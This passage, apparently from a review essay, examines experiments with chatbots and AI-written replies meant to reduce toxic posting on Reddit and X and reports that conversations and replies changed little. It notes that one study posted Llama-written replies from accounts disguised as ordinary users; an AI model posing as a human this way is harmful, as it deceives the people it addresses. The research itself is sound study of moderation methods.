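The question "Why do you think you wrote that?" led many users to justify themselves. Some said that the other person had deserved it, and one cited the First Amendment. Li, Soylu and Manning had seen a similar reaction when their Alexa chatbot asked people why they had said something offensive. However, some users stopped justifying themselves. One first described the disgusting things that a man had written to them, but admitted having "said something I shouldn't have" after the chatbot suggested a more civil way to respond.

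While the first wave was still running, the researchers noticed that conversations kept failing in similar ways, so they redesigned the chatbots. The new ones asked broader opening questions and were instructed to be casual, not to judge the user and not to focus on particular comments. Users were hostile in 11% of these conversations, compared with 29% in the first wave, and reflected on their own behaviour in 34%, compared with 12%.

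The broader questions may not explain the difference between the waves, because users were not randomly assigned to a wave and everyone in a wave received the same kind of question. The invitation also changed. The first version told users that an algorithm had flagged their comment as toxic and asked if they wanted to talk about it. The second asked only whether they would talk about how they interacted on Reddit. People who were angry about losing a comment had more reason to accept the first invitation, and the share of users who accepted it was twice as large.

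| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Users invited | 1,995 | 5,398 |
| Agreed to take part | 20% | 9% |
| Answered the first question, among those given a chatbot | 89% | 75% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with reflection | 12% | 34% |
| Hostile conversations per 100 invitations | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Reflective conversations per 100 invitations | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The last two rows estimate what would have happened if everyone who agreed had been given a chatbot. For reflection in the second wave, the calculation is:

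0.092 × 0.75 × 0.34 ≈ 0.023

By this estimate, the gentler approach produced about as many reflective conversations per invitation as the blunter one, and far fewer hostile ones. We would expect this if the new invitation mainly put off people who would have sworn at the chatbot. Moderators might still prefer the gentler approach because it leads to less hostility, but the result is weak evidence that a broad question can make a hostile person more thoughtful. A fairer test would be to send everyone the same invitation and then choose the opening question at random.

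### Condescension and welcome advice

Users often complained that the chatbots were condescending, particularly in the first wave. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" Another received a long suggestion about behaving more civilly and replied, "This is silly and unnecessary." A third accused the chatbot of "gaslighting" by making them responsible for the atmosphere on Reddit. Foote and colleagues report that several users felt this way but give no exact number.

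Telling the chatbots to be kind did not prevent these complaints, and one published exchange suggests why. A user said they had written the comment because the other person was stupid, and insulted that person's nationality. The chatbot answered, "I understand that you had a strong reaction", and added that name-calling is not productive or respectful. Acknowledging a reaction usually makes someone sound more receptive, but the chatbot then told the user something they must already have known, as adults often do with small children.

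This user seemed to take it well, though. The chatbot asked whether they would like some suggestions, as a counsellor trained in motivational interviewing might, and the user replied "Sure!!!" The exclamation marks could be sarcastic, but the researchers thought the user received the suggestions well. People have less reason to find advice patronising when they have agreed to hear it.

Other users, who already had a problem they wanted to solve, were grateful. One wrote, "Great advice here. Thanks for sharing that." Another called the conversation "cathartic" and promised to spread less toxicity. A third wanted to know how to take part in important discussions without getting drawn into the worst of them.

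Users were especially resistant to stories and reminders of community rules. Stories had worked better for Kalla and Broockman's canvassers, who talked about immigrants they knew. The storytelling chatbot was told to describe the dangers of toxic comments and the benefits of changing, so its stories were closer to fables, with the user as the bad example. Foote and colleagues suggest that some approaches that work between people make users defensive when a chatbot uses them.

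Users also complained that the chatbot lacked the context to judge them. One had insulted a company's chief executive while agreeing with the person they were replying to, and the chatbot apparently treated this as an attack on that person. Even a polite lecture can seem condescending when it is based on a misunderstanding. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, especially if they were given the whole discussion.

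### What users did over the next month

The researchers compared users' public comments in the four weeks before the removal with those in the four weeks after. They used Perspective to measure the average toxicity of each person's comments and the share that scored at least 0.5 on its scale from 0 to 1. They also checked whether moderators removed more of the person's comments and, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account.

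No chatbot made a statistically significant difference to any of these outcomes. The table combines the chatbots in each wave and compares them with that wave's control group. The paper reports toxicity in units of two standard deviations (SDs), so the figures here are double those in the paper.

| Outcome | First wave (95% confidence interval) | Second wave (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
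| Average toxicity | −0.09 SD (−0.32 to 0.15) | +0.05 SD (−0.13 to 0.22) |
| Share of toxic comments | −0.04 SD (−0.28 to 0.19) | +0.03 SD (−0.15 to 0.20) |
| Another comment removed | −2.4 percentage points (−13.2 to 8.4) | +0.2 percentage points (−8.0 to 8.5) |
| Account suspended | Not measured | −0.8 percentage points (−6.3 to 4.6) |

The second-wave chatbots had much better conversations than the first, but their users behaved no better afterwards. A researcher who had read only the transcripts would have misjudged what the redesign achieved.

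The confidence intervals rule out a large improvement, but in both waves they include a reduction as small as the one Hangartner and colleagues found in later xenophobic tweets (0.10 SD). The chatbots also didn't drive people away, since users commented about as much as the control group.

The control group had also received some correction. Everyone in the experiment had had a comment removed, and in the first wave everyone had read that an algorithm had classified it as toxic. The experiment therefore measures what a conversation adds to this correction, which may be less than it would add if nobody had objected before.

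### Why the good conversations made no difference

Foote and colleagues favor the explanation that the people who talked thoughtfully had rarely posted anything toxic before, and so had little room to improve. Their finding that people whose earlier comments were more toxic were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot supports this.

The link between earlier toxicity and hostile conversations is much weaker than the paper suggests. According to the paper, the probability of a hostile conversation rose by 0.80 when earlier toxicity went from one standard deviation below average to one above. That is impossible, because only about a fifth of conversations were hostile. The figure seems to be a coefficient on a different scale, and the unscaled coefficient in the appendix implies a difference of 7 or 8 percentage points.

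The explanation also depends on reflective users having had less toxic histories. The evidence for this is even weaker, because their histories tended to be less toxic but the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

There also seems to have been room for improvement, since roughly 60% to 70% of users in the control groups had at least one more comment removed within four weeks. Compared with other users who answered a chatbot, those who reflected were 13 percentage points more likely to have another comment removed in the first wave and 2 points less likely in the second, but neither difference was significant. Removals are a rough measure, because moderators also remove comments for reasons other than toxicity, but many of the users who talked thoughtfully to a chatbot apparently went on breaking the rules.

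The researchers also considered whether the chatbots had improved some people and made others worse, so that the effects cancelled out. If so, users who reflected would probably have changed differently from those who didn't, or hostile users differently from friendly ones. They found neither difference, which makes cancelling less likely, although the groups were small enough to hide a moderate effect.

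Some users may have only given the chatbot the answers they thought were expected. Others may have meant what they said and then slipped back the next time someone annoyed them. One said they wanted more uplifting discussions but found it easy to "backslide". If-then plans might have helped these users, but the chatbots gave general advice and the experiment had no follow-up. Foote and colleagues suggest that future chatbots could ask for a commitment and check in later.

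Other users were fully aware of their behaviour. One enjoyed being able to "vent out vitriol" without consequences, and another admitted to being rude to people but thought they deserved it. A conversation that helps people notice their own behaviour is of little use to users who already know how they behave and don't mind.

A simpler explanation is that too few people had a conversation that could have changed them. The typical user sent only three messages, and only about 96 of the 553 people in the chatbot groups (17%) reflected on their behaviour at all. If each of these people had become 20 percentage points less likely to have another comment removed, the average for the chatbot groups would have fallen by only about 3.5 points (0.174 × 20), too small a change for the experiment to detect. The conversations may have helped a few people, but inviting thousands of users to chat would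 still do little to make a community more civil, especially since nearly nine out of ten declined or ignored the invitation.

### Public replies written by AI

A public reply avoids this problem because nobody has to agree to receive it. Bär and colleagues compared their prewritten replies to hateful posts on X with replies that Meta's Llama 3 wrote for each post. They told the model to write 30 to 40 words, respond to what the post said and stay respectful. For an appeal to empathy, it also had to explain why the post was harmful and show concern for the people the post targeted. The replies came from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users and occasionally posted about topics such as sunsets.

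| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Hateful posts over the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.1 | +3.4% |
| Prewritten appeal to empathy | 3.9% | 9.2 | +3.0% |
| AI-written appeal to empathy | 3.7% | 8.2 | +9.7% |
| Prewritten warning | 7.7% | 8.0 | +1.9% |
| AI-written warning | 5.2% | 9.2 | +4.5% |

The researchers concluded that AI-written replies don't work and may backfire. Users who received an AI-written appeal to empathy were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post than users who received no reply, after adjustment for differences between the two groups (p = 0.035). But the prewritten appeals did almost as badly. If these results are real, the problem is the appeal itself, or getting any reply from a stranger. Users may be less willing to delete a post after a public reproach because deleting it would look like giving in.

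The evidence against having AI write the replies comes from direct comparisons with prewritten ones. Users posted 0.84 more hateful messages after an AI-written warning than after a prewritten one (p = 0.032), and toxicity rose more after an AI-written appeal to empathy than after a prewritten one (p = 0.048). Four of the study's 18 main comparisons, which include comparisons with no reply, had p-values below 0.05. About one would be expected by chance if none of the replies had any effect. However, all four p-values were above 0.02, and none would survive a strict correction for the number of tests.

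The experiment gives no reason to expect AI-written replies to help, and little reason to think they do much harm. The AI-written appeals seemed to work worst on subscribers to X's paid service, who posted more hate after receiving them, relative to other users. This would matter if another experiment found the same, because X promotes subscribers' posts.

Bär and colleagues suggest that users may have recognised the text as AI-written and felt deceived. This is plausible, because people are sensitive to fake sympathy, but the experiment only recorded what users posted, not what they thought of the replies. The Reddit chatbots were open about being chatbots and had no measurable effect on behaviour either, so honesty alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Still, a company or government that disguised its chatbots as ordinary users would risk a scandal for a very small benefit at best.

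### Replies tailored to the person

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict these results, partly because the two papers define "contextualised" differently. Bär and colleagues called a reply contextualised if the model wrote it after reading the hateful post. Cima and colleagues called such replies generic, and their contextualised replies also drew on the community, the conversation or the person who had written the toxic message.

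The researchers tested 36 versions of a system built on Llama 2, an older Meta model. Some versions read up to two earlier messages in the conversation. Some read ten of the user's previous posts, or a summary of twenty posts that described the user's style and interests. They also trained some versions on discussions from political communities on Reddit so that the replies would fit in there.

Crowdworkers found replies more suitable and more persuasive when the system combined the conversation with the user's history in a simple way. Several other combinations did no better than the generic version or made the replies worse. Giving a model more information about someone therefore doesn't guarantee a better reply, at least for models of that generation.

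The people who had written the toxic messages never saw these replies, so "persuasive" in the title refers only to the opinions of onlookers. Onlookers and recipients may also react differently to a personalised reply. If a stranger corrected the colleague by mentioning things they had posted months earlier, an onlooker might think the reply well informed, while the colleague might worry that someone was monitoring them.

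### What bystanders make of a chatbot

According to *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review of earlier research, whether counterspeech seems to work depends heavily on what researchers measure. In these studies of AI-written public replies, only Bär and colleagues tracked what the people who posted hate did next.

Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, also worked on a real platform, but they measured how other people reacted. They posted 753 AI-written replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in Poland, and compared these tweets with others that received no such reply. Among tweets with at least ten views, a reply reduced engagement by more than 20%. This resembles the fall in likes that Gennaro and colleagues found after replies written by people, but it doesn't show that the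 people who posted the hateful tweets went on to write fewer of them.

In *Echoes of Discord*, Song, Perez and colleagues (2025) studied how Reddit users who had posted hate reacted when other people objected. They found that 47% came back without being hateful, 20% came back with more hate and 33% did not return. The figures have no comparison group, so some of these users might have calmed down anyway. The same analysis of chatbot replies would at least show whether users respond with more hostility to chatbots than to people.

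In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied only bystanders, and only in a laboratory. Their 52 participants were young adults in China, mostly undergraduates, who opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet about it. Each participant read eight hateful posts on an imitation of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. A reply written by GPT-5 under the name Civilbot followed each post. Each reply was a question or a statement, had a friendly or a critical tone, and appealed to reason or to feelings.

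On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated Civilbot 3.33 on average for credibility but only 2.84 for the strength of its reasons. They preferred replies that appealed to reason, especially in a friendly tone. Friendly questions that appealed to feelings, the combination closest to the usual advice, were among the worst rated and got the fewest likes. However, that comparison was exploratory, and participants reported relatively large gains in their own readiness to speak up after such questions. Overall, neither the form, the tone nor the kind of appeal significantly affected that readiness.

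The interviews help to explain why appeals to feelings did badly. Some participants found it hollow when Civilbot declared that it stood with a group, and one said that "it's just typing words". Others liked genuine questions but found rhetorical ones rude. Participants' own replies to the hateful posts tended to be harsh, but several felt uneasy about a machine attacking a person.

A few participants wanted to add a comment because Civilbot had missed the point, while some took its poor performance as a sign that they would do no better. Others were relieved that it had objected because they no longer had to. This relief could become a problem if platforms used such chatbots widely, because influential members of a speaker's own group might leave the objecting to the chatbot, and Munger's results suggest that speakers listen to those members most.
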